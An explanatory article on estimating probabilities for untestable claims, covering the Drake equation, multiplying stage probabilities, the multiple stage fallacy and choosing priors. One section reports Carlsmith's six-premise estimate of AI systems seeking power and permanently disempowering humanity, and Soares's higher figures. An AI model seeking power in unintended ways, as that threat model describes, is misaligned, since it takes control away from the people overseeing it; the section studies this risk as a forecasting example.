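# Estimating the Probability of Claims That Cannot Be Tested: Factor Products, Judged Priors and Trend Extrapolation

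## What a probability means when there is nothing to count

A probability usually rests on a record of past cases. An insurer prices a policy by counting how many similar drivers crashed last year, and a weather service can check its rain forecasts against the weather that followed. Some claims have no such record. Nobody has a tally of planets on which life did and did not begin, or of civilisations that did and did not survive some dangerous invention. Yet astronomers have to decide whether a search for alien radio signals is worth the telescope time, and officials have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that has never happened. Many of them estimate a probability anyway, and statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about what such a number means, or whether it means anything.

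Claims like these are hard or impossible to test, for different reasons. Some can never be tested. The statement that no civilisation exists farther away than light can ever travel to us is true or false, but no observation will settle it. Other claims will be settled too late to help. People alive in 2100 will know whether a pandemic killed a billion people this century, but governments must decide long before then what to spend on preventing one. Still others can be checked only through related facts. Nobody can watch a hundred young planets to see how many produce life, but astronomers can look for gases that living things give off in the atmospheres of distant planets, and a probe might find microbes on Mars.

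A claim can move from one of these groups to another. Until the 1990s astronomers had not observed any planets around other sun-like stars, so the share of stars with planets was a matter of opinion, but they now measure it. One unmistakable signal would prove that other civilisations exist, but no length of silence would disprove it.

### Frequency and degree of belief

On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion within a group. A driver's chance of crashing, for example, is the share of drivers who crash. This group is called the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the estimator treats as similar enough to the new one, and it can be hard to choose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the philosopher Alan Hájek considers his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the proportion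 who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups, so it is unclear which proportion is his chance.

The problem is worse for a unique event. A coin tossed only once lands heads either 100% or 0% of the time, however it is weighted, so its record is no use for judging its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this limit and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, we cannot assign a probability to our being alone in the galaxy or to a catastrophe without precedent. The economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who were not frequentists of this kind, also refused to put numbers on some uncertainties.

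The rival view takes a probability to be a degree of belief, which a person can hold even about a single case. Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working separately between the wars, proposed to measure it by betting. Your degree of belief in a claim is the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices must be consistent with one another. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of someone who will pay $0.50 for a ticket that wins if it rains today and $0.60 for one that wins if it does not. A bookmaker who sells this person both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability is safe from it.

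A bet on a claim that nobody can check never pays out, so even someone quite sure that there is life beyond the observable universe would be foolish to stake a cent on it. Hájek concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that such a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for the claim, so the betting account is at best incomplete. De Finetti, a founder of the approach people rely on when they put numbers on untestable claims, may have gone further. On Berkovitz's reading in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he assigned probabilities only to verifiable events, a restriction that nearly all his interpreters have missed. It would allow a probability for the pandemic, which people will one day be able to check, but not for the civilisation beyond the horizon.

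A bet on a claim that cannot be tested never pays, but degrees of belief can be judged by their accuracy instead. The philosopher James Joyce gave each true claim the value 1 and each false claim the value 0, and measured how far a person's degrees of belief lie from those values. He showed that for any set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set obeying them that lies closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. For example, the confused bettor's beliefs of 0.50 in rain and 0.60 in no rain give a total squared error of 0.61 if it rains and 0.41 if it stays dry. Beliefs of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.605 and 0.405, both slightly lower. The result holds even if nobody ever learns the answer, as long as there is one.

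Still, the rules are easy to satisfy. They govern how degrees of belief fit together but leave each one almost free, so a person may assign 0.999 to an absurd claim as long as they assign 0.001 to its denial. Berkovitz objects that de Finetti never meant to license this and expected people to reason rigorously from all the information they had. But that requirement applies to how a person reasons, and an outsider who sees only the number cannot tell whether the person met it.

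Stated probabilities connect with the world through *calibration*, the match between the probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster calls a hundred different things 70% likely and about seventy of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. As Joyce also pointed out, accuracy involves more than calibration. Suppose that five of ten events happen. Someone who gave every event 50% is perfectly calibrated but has not helped us tell which ones will happen. Someone who gave 90% to the five that happened and 20% to the five that did not is worse calibrated but far more useful. The limits of calibration are even clearer for a claim without a record, because any evidence of calibration has to come from the forecaster's performance on other claims.

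### The Drake equation

The standard example of a number for an untestable claim comes from radio astronomy. In 1960 Frank Drake, a young astronomer at the observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, pointed a telescope at two nearby stars to listen for artificial signals, and heard none. The attempt drew enough attention that the US National Academy of Sciences asked him to convene a meeting on the subject the following year. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake (2014), in *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, recounts that the day before the guests arrived he still had no agenda. He listed the things that govern how many detectable civilisations the Milky Way contains, saw that they multiply together, and on 1 November 1961 wrote the result on a blackboard:

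N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect.

| Factor | Meaning | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed in the galaxy per year (at first, sun-like stars only) | Measured to within about a factor of ten |
| fp | Share of those stars that have planets | Measured, close to 1 |
| ne | Planets per such system that could support life | Partly measured |
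| fl | Share of those planets on which life begins | Unmeasured |
| fi | Share of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | Unmeasured |
| fc | Share of intelligent civilisations that develop detectable technology | Unmeasured |
| L | Average number of years for which they stay detectable | Unmeasured |

The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilisations that start up each year. Multiplying by L gives the number present at any one time, just as a hotel with ten arrivals a day and an average stay of three nights holds about thirty guests. This assumes that civilisations have started up at a steady rate.

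In 1961 only the rate of star formation, R*, had a reasonably well known value, and the participants at Green Bank guessed the rest. They took one new star a year, planets around 20 to 50% of stars, one to five habitable planets in each system, a 10 to 20% chance that an intelligent species would send out signals, and a signalling lifetime, L, of 1,000 to 100 million years. They put the chances that life would appear (fl) and that intelligence would evolve (fi) at 100%. The lowest guesses multiply to 20 civilisations and the highest to 50 million. L accounts for a factor of 100,000 in that range, and the other guesses for a factor of 25. The range should have been wider, because the participants knew almost nothing about fl and fi but gave each a single value. If they had guessed that life begins on one suitable planet in a million, the low end would have been 0.00002 civilisations.

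Since then astronomers have learned much more about the factors on the left-hand side of the product. The Kepler space telescope's observations imply at least one planet per star on average. The number of habitable planets is less certain. The 2014 article cites an estimate that about 20% of sun-like stars have an Earth-size planet in the right orbit, while Nadia Drake (2021), in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, gives a figure of about half for planetary systems around such stars. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as habitable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found values of ne ranging from below one in a trillion, among writers who think Earth's circumstances extraordinarily rare, to above one, among those who count icy moons. They attribute much of the disagreement to how writers divide conditions between factors,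 since some include in ne a condition that others leave for fl.

The other four are *unmeasured factors*, which someone has to set by judgement because no relevant observations exist. Life is known on one planet, and that planet is a poor sample because we could not have been born on one where life failed to start, a bias statisticians call a *selection effect*. L is the time for which a civilisation remains detectable. It depends on how good the searcher's instruments are, and it may be much shorter than the civilisation's lifetime, or longer if a beacon outlasts its makers. Frank Drake thought L was the least known factor and remarked that the answer would be only as good as the factor we know least about. Sixty years of discoveries about planets support his remark, since they have hardly narrowed N.

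Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published values of N. They range from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁸, some eleven powers of ten, and 64% are above 100. N can be below one because it is the average number of detectable civilisations expected in a galaxy like ours. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, about one such galaxy in 3,300 would have one. If civilisations arise independently, the chance that a galaxy has none is about e⁻ᴺ, which is 37% when N is 1 and practically zero when N is 100. This formula turns an expected count into the probability that we are alone, and across the published values that probability runs from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

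The historian of astronomy Steven Dick complained that each scientist brought "his own prejudices and assumptions" to the Drake equation. He said the estimates spanned eight orders of magnitude, a spread he thought was perhaps without parallel in science. Sandberg and colleagues complain that the published values lie too close together given how little anyone knows. Both complaints can be right, since authors who shared the same assumptions might agree closely and still be wrong.

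Some of the criticism misses what the equation was for. It first served as the programme of a meeting, and Jill Tarter of the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations, calls it "a great way to organize our ignorance". Frank Drake put N between one and a billion, perhaps around 10,000, and admitted that his estimate changed each time he thought about it. Still, it goes too far to say that nobody ever wanted a number. Interviewed for Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake recalled that he had wanted to see whether he could quantify the number of civilisations, and people have been filling in the factors ever since.

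### Terms for an uncertain number

Several factors in the Drake equation are *conditional probabilities*, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. For example, the chance that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/3. Multiplying this by the chance of an odd number, 1/2, gives the chance of both, 1/6. Similarly, fi is the chance of intelligence on a planet that already has life, so it would be a mistake to use the chance of intelligence on any planet, with or without life.

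Evidence changes a degree of belief from a *prior*, held before the evidence, to a *posterior*, held after it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 50% chance that a patch of sky contains a transmitter, and a survey that would have an 80% chance of detecting one hears nothing. The probability of hearing nothing was 20% if there was a transmitter and 100% if there was not. The posterior is therefore (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. If the survey had had only a 1% chance of detecting the transmitter, the same silence would have lowered the astronomer's probability only from 50% to 49.7%.

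A *point estimate* is a single best value with no range, such as "L is 10,000 years". A *distribution* spreads probability over the possible values, for instance 25% on anything under 1,000 years, 50% on 1,000 to a million, and 25% on anything longer. When the possible values differ enormously, people compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so 30,000 is two orders of magnitude larger than 300. A *log-uniform distribution* gives each order of magnitude within its range the same probability. If L is log-uniform between 100 years and 10 billion years, a range of eight orders of magnitude, each one has a probability of one in eight.

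That last distribution also shows why the *mean* and the *median* can differ so much. The median, the value with half the probability on either side, is a million years. The mean, the average weighted by probability, is about 540 million years, because a small chance of billions of years dominates the sum. Someone who reported only the mean would give a figure that L has less than one chance in six of reaching. The ratio of mean to median can be even larger for a product of uncertain factors. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32.

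The Drake equation is a *factor product*, an estimate made by multiplying several quantities or conditional probabilities. The astrophysicist Sara Seager has used the same form to estimate how many planets with gas-producing biospheres the next telescopes might detect. The other common method is *trend extrapolation*, which means fitting a curve to past observations and reading off values outside the observed range. A demographer, for example, might draw a line through a century of censuses and continue it to 2100. Trend extrapolation needs a series of relevant measurements, and nobody has one for alien civilisations. A factor product can start with no data, which is why people use it for the strangest claims. The first step in a factor product is to decide what the factors are.

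## Splitting a claim into factors

Few people have any sense of how likely it is that a probe will find living microbes on Mars by 2060, but most can say something about the steps it would take. Life must have begun on Mars or arrived there from elsewhere, and some of it must have survived. A probe must drill where it survives, and its instruments must recognise it. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 20%, 30%, 20% and 50% can multiply them to get 0.6% for the whole claim.

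To split a claim properly, the estimator lists in order the stages that must all happen and estimates the probability of each one, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. The estimator then looks for other routes to the same outcome.

In the Mars example, the assumption matters most at the drilling step. Given what we know about Mars now, a probe that landed at random would be very unlikely to find life. But if microbes do live there, they may give off methane that orbiters can trace to its source, and space agencies would then know where to drill. The 20% estimate assumes that microbes live there. The claim could also be true by another route. Earlier landers may have carried bacteria from Earth, and a probe could find their descendants even if Mars never had life of its own. The estimator can add that possibility to the total or reword the claim to rule it out.

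### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For four stages A, B, C and D,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

where the upright bar means "given". The rule is exact and holds for any events whatever, because it only applies the definition of conditional probability several times over. The order makes no difference to the answer, so the estimator can choose whichever order makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge. Most people follow the order of time.

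A product of probabilities shrinks quickly as stages are added. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, so a plan can look safe at every step and still be more likely to fail than to work. Six stages at 50% give 1.6%. Twenty-four stages at 95% give 29%, and each would have to be about 99.6% for the product to reach 90%.

The product can be badly wrong if the estimator forgets to make each factor conditional on the earlier ones. If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance that 100 draws are all blue is 1/3. The first bean is blue with probability 1/3, and if it is blue then so are all the others, so the remaining 99 factors are 1. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Each draw taken alone does have a 1/3 chance of being blue, but this calculation counts a single uncertainty, the colour of the jar, 100 times.

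### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. They were a free-for-all among many candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of nomination at 74%. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages would have given 25%.

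The episode prompted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, to describe a general error. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he defines it as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, multiplying them and ending up with a small number. He thinks three mistakes usually cause it.

One mistake is to use unconditional probabilities. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 competing for delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early contests. Even people who know to condition each factor on the earlier ones find this hard, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than living through it.

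A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks a candidate is equally likely to be a strong or a weak campaigner, and that a strong one passes each stage 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Before the first stage, the analyst would correctly estimate a 50% chance of passing any single stage. But a candidate who passes the first stage is 90% likely to be strong, and so has an 82% chance of passing the second. For a candidate who keeps passing, the chance rises to 89% at the third stage and then stays close to 90%. The probability of passing all six stages is 27%, about seventeen times the result of multiplying six estimates of 50%.

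Another mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky did not think this affected Silver's forecast much. The last mistake is choosing numbers from the middle of the scale. People hesitate to say 97%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, so each extra stage lowers the total, and a sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to add stages. In March 2016 the market price implied about 90% for Trump's delegates and 80% for the convention. Yudkowsky remarks how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market behind them.

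A good part of the error in Silver's estimate lay in the early stages. If we keep his 50% for the first four stages and put 90% and 80% on the last two, the total rises only from 1.6% to 4.5%. In a passage that the discussion site MetaFilter quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver thought that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach 12% with the same last two stages, the first four would need about 64% each. Silver either rated Trump too low to begin with or did not raise his chances enough after each imagined success. The poll analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model, and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time.

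Yudkowsky's advice was never to reason in this way. His worst example was an estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had made the estimate, replied to each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance of this happening given that society had not collapsed. He had also considered other routes to revival. He expected it to work by scanning the brain and simulating it, and gave physical revival a probability below 0.1%. He was not a sceptic looking for a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work and had set the probability at which he would sign up before he did the calculation.

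Kaufman partly accepted the objection about middling probabilities. His first version had so many entries for "something else goes wrong" that together they made failure 75% likely, and he later cut them back. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several unlikely things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post illustrated this with Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case most of the later obstacles would be smaller too.

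Kaufman's main argument for the method is that businesses rely on it. An online shop estimates what share of visitors will look at an item, what share of those will put it in the basket and what share of those will pay. Multiplying these shares gives a better forecast of sales than a single guess. But a shop can measure each share on thousands of visitors, so its success is good evidence for the arithmetic but little evidence that the method works when someone estimates the stages by judgement.

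In the comments on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an online dialogue about AI training, another defender coined the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule is false. The equation is true, and people go wrong when they treat optional stages as required or fail to imagine themselves in a world where the earlier stages have happened. Similarly, several people who replied to Yudkowsky objected to the name "multiple stage fallacy" because it lets critics dismiss an estimate just by pointing to how many stages it has. Critics need to say which factor is too low or which stage is unnecessary.

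### Several routes to one outcome

When any one of several events would be enough, middling probabilities combine into a high one instead of a low one. If ten independent faults could each sink a ship, and each has a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Six independent routes at 50% each give 63/64, or 98%, and a writer who keeps adding routes can make nearly anything look certain. Ignoring the conditional probabilities distorts the result here too. Someone who treated the draws from the jar as independent would be almost certain of getting at least one blue bean in 100, when the chance is still one third.

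People also give an event and the routes to it probabilities that do not fit together. Kaufman imagines someone who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. These figures are consistent only if the two wars would always come together. Asking about each war separately has raised the total without anyone noticing. Most arguments that something could happen in many ways give no numbers, so the reader cannot tell how likely any of the ways is or whether a single obstacle would block them all.

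A careful estimate multiplies the probabilities of the stages, then adds the probability of reaching the outcome another way. Let p be the product of the stages, and let q be the chance that the outcome happens anyway if at least one stage fails. The full probability is then p + (1 − p) × q. If p is 5% and q is 2%, the total is about 7%. If q is 10%, the total is 14.5%, and most of it comes from routes that are not on the list. If p is only 0.1%, a q of 1% makes the total eleven times p. A product of stages is therefore a lower limit on the probability, and the smaller it is, the more the full estimate depends on routes the estimator left out.

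### Six premises about AI

One estimate of the risk from AI is a full example of this method, with a detailed objection and a reply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems in a way that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He divided the claim into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave his own probabilities for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), stressing that he had chosen them off the cuff.

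| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 90% |
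| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Soares's figures multiply to about 69%. Carlsmith rounded his own product to 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not satisfy every premise. He called the figure unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever was on his mind, and using low and high values for every premise gave a range from about 1% to about 40%.

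Carlsmith foresaw most of the objections to the method. He warned that people may not adjust their estimates enough when they assume the earlier premises are true, that they may avoid very high probabilities, so that every extra premise lowers the answer, and that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. But he also warned that using fewer premises, or guessing the conclusion's probability directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen.

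Soares thought that these warnings had not protected the estimate. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that the format had largely produced it. He also thought that the premises depend on one another more than the figures reflect. If the first one or two stages named in advance do happen, some underlying force has probably caused them and will tend to cause the rest, so the later conditional probabilities should be close to 100%. Soares suspected himself of the same bias, because his own figures came to 77% for a three-premise version but only 69% for six premises.

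Carlsmith himself wrote the three-premise version, in an appendix, and also reached about 5% with it. If the number of premises had driven his answer, the shorter argument should have given a higher probability. This is weak evidence, though, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

The two columns of figures show where Carlsmith and Soares disagree, which would be much harder to find out from their overall estimates of 5% and 69% alone. Those estimates differ by a factor of about 13, and on a logarithmic scale nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from two premises, that safe systems are difficult to build and that damage would grow into a total loss of power. On the second premise, Carlsmith saw a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, which he put at about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment of everyone, and he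 thought the world might react in time. Soares replied that few systems would be capable of the first but not the second. He also expected governments to waste any warning, as he believed they were wasting the warning of Covid-19. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but cited the public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as evidence the other way.

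Carlsmith had presented catastrophe as a series of events that must all happen, which makes survival likely by default, since only one of them has to fail. Soares also tried the reverse, supposing that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach safety seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which were not his own estimates, to show that moderate uncertainty can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one the estimator writes as a series of conditions that must all hold.

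Carlsmith answered that survival does not require all three, because people might, for instance, solve the problem in less than 20 years. This is a fair criticism of that chain, and estimators can check their own work the same way. If they write both an outcome and its opposite as chains, the two products should sum to 100%. If the products are 5% and 22.5%, at least one chain contains a stage that its outcome does not require or a number that is too low.

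Carlsmith's general defence was that some claims really do have many separate parts. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying many small probabilities is correct for that claim. The skill is in finding the divisions a claim actually has. If one hidden cause would drive several stages, the estimator should make it a stage of its own. For Trump's nomination in 2016, this would have meant first asking how likely it was that he was a very effective campaigner.

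In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he was considering raising his probability for the fifth premise, because worlds with $1 trillion of damage and worlds with total disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that put his overall estimate above 10%. He did not publish new figures for the separate premises with it, but raising the fifth from 40% to 80% would by itself have brought the product above 10%.

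A reader can also replace a single factor, as Carlsmith invited people to do with his forecast of technical progress. Anyone certain that such systems will exist by 2070 gets about 8% by multiplying Carlsmith's other five numbers. But changing one factor may require changing others. Soares would have been much more hopeful if the systems came after 2070, since people would have had longer to prepare. By the same reasoning, someone who expects them very soon may have to raise the probabilities of the later premises.

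### Experiments on splitting

Psychologists have tested whether splitting makes estimates more accurate, though mainly for quantities whose true values they could look up. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. They randomly assigned people either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate parts that multiply to give it. They scored each answer by its error ratio, the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger, so guesses of half and double the true value both score 2. The table gives each group's average error ratio (geometric mean).

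| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, whole | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
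| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six very large quantities, and the improvements for area, car accidents and wheat were far too big to attribute to chance. Of the four smaller quantities, it reduced the error for the coin and increased it for the other three, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically clear. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the large quantities, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing instead gives a median gain of about fourfold.

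They also reanalyzed two earlier experiments and found a similar pattern. In one, people who estimated six very large and uncertain quantities directly were typically off by a factor of 99, while people who split them were off by a factor of 3. For five familiar quantities, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

MacGregor and Armstrong argue that people have little grasp of numbers in the millions, and that a good split spares them from guessing one. A mistake in Armstrong's own earlier paper supports this. It gave the number of cards that listeners had sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers repeated the figure without noticing. But splitting helps only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants they were not, since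 people's guesses at each part varied as widely as their guesses at the total. One part was the population of the United States, which anybody could have looked up, and the median participant got it wrong by a factor of nearly two. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied, so two overestimates of 20% make one of 44%.

They therefore suggest a trial before anyone relies on a split. The estimator asks about 20 people to estimate both the whole and the parts, then compares how widely the answers vary. If the answers vary less for the whole, it is better not to split. The test does not require the true answer, so it works for claims nobody can check. The Drake equation may well fail it, because published values for the number of habitable planets per system vary even more widely than published values of N. This is partly because writers define that factor differently.

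Splitting the question into factors did not correct people's overconfidence either. People who estimated the answer directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. People who split the question expected 33% to, but only 9% did.

All these estimates were of quantities. A probability cannot run into the millions, so the main benefit of splitting may not carry over, except perhaps to very small chances. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the risk of dying of botulism in the next year, about one in 100 million for an American, but did not test any such case. Much of the evidence on splitting probabilities is anecdotal. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader quoted a forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters there split questions all the time.

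Recent experiments on probabilities have used language models, which can answer hundreds of questions under different instructions. Researchers grade the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions and compared 37 elaborate prompts with a plain request for a probability. A prompt to split up the event raised the Brier score by 0.007, a prompt for a rough calculation from component guesses raised it by 0.008, and a prompt to split up the time period lowered it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

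Two prompts that asked for explicit reasoning with conditional probabilities made forecasts worse, which shows as a higher score. An instruction to use Bayes' rule raised the score by 0.030. In a second round with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt written by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It asked for the odds of the event given each of two or three related statements, and it raised the score by 0.023.

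The results do not show the pull towards zero that Yudkowsky warned of. The average forecast was 46.0% when the prompt told the models to split the event and 45.3% when it did not. But questions that resolve within a few weeks are unlikely to involve a chain of six stages.

Splitting did better in a test with newer models. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about the last months of 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before giving a final probability. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them. The version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of repeated random samples of the questions. However, Gemini 3 Pro could weigh the sub-forecasts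 as it liked and did not have to multiply them. It also had more research to read, some of which GPT-5 had gathered two days later, so the extra information may explain as much of the gain as the splitting does.

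## Putting a number on a factor nobody has measured

Even when an estimator splits a claim carefully, at least one factor usually remains that nobody has measured. The clearest case in the Drake equation is fl, the share of suitable planets on which life begins. The estimator still has to enter something for it, preferably a distribution rather than a point estimate. Ways to choose one include treating all values as equally likely, reasoning from the one known case, counting the times an event could have happened but did not, and asking experts.

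### Treating all values alike

Under the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to prefer one possibility to another can give them all the same probability. This works for a die, where the six faces are the obvious possibilities, but a fraction such as fl has no obvious list of possibilities. A uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal stretches of the range from 0 to 1, implies a 1% chance that fl is below 0.01. A log-uniform prior from one in ten billion to 1 puts that chance at 80%, because eight of its ten orders of magnitude lie below 0.01.

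| Prior on fl | Chance that fl is below 0.01 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 | 80% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.043 |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻²⁰ to 1 | 90% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.022 |

Each row could describe a person who knows nothing about fl, yet the medians differ by a factor of up to five billion. The uniform prior amounts to being 99% sure that life is not rare, although it looks neutral. Many astronomers prefer the log-uniform prior because it expresses ignorance even of the order of magnitude, and *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) adopts one for the number of planets with life in the galaxy for that reason. However, a log-uniform prior needs a lower limit, and nobody has a reason to set it at 10⁻¹⁰ rather than 10⁻²⁰.

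The prior named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys needs no floor. Its density is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)), which puts extra probability near 0 and near 1. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, argues for it because he thinks an unbiased prior on life's origin should have a mean of one half and make the fraction as likely to lie above one half as below it. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's prior, proportional to 1/(f(1 − f)), also meets these requirements and puts even more weight near 0 and 1. It reflects the idea that life probably begins on nearly all suitable planets or on hardly any, since it would be odd if the laws of nature led to a fraction near half. But its total probability is infinite, so Kipping uses the Jeffreys prior instead. His requirements are a weak test of bias because they treat fractions of 0.4 and 10⁻⁴⁰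 as equally pessimistic, although the galaxy would be full of life in the first case and empty in the second.

An estimator who sets a prior for each factor also has to decide whether the factors are correlated. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) considers how discovering simple life on another planet should change our estimate of the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to spread through space. The discovery lowers the expected chance of spreading if the priors on the chances of life, intelligence and spreading are independent, whether uniform or log-uniform, but raises it if the prior makes the three chances always equal.

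Indifference therefore cannot supply a best value for an unmeasured factor, but it is useful for checking whether a conclusion holds under every prior in the table or depends on which one is chosen.

### One early start

At least one observation bears on fl. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and life appeared within a few hundred million years, perhaps sooner. Many scientists have concluded from this that life begins easily.

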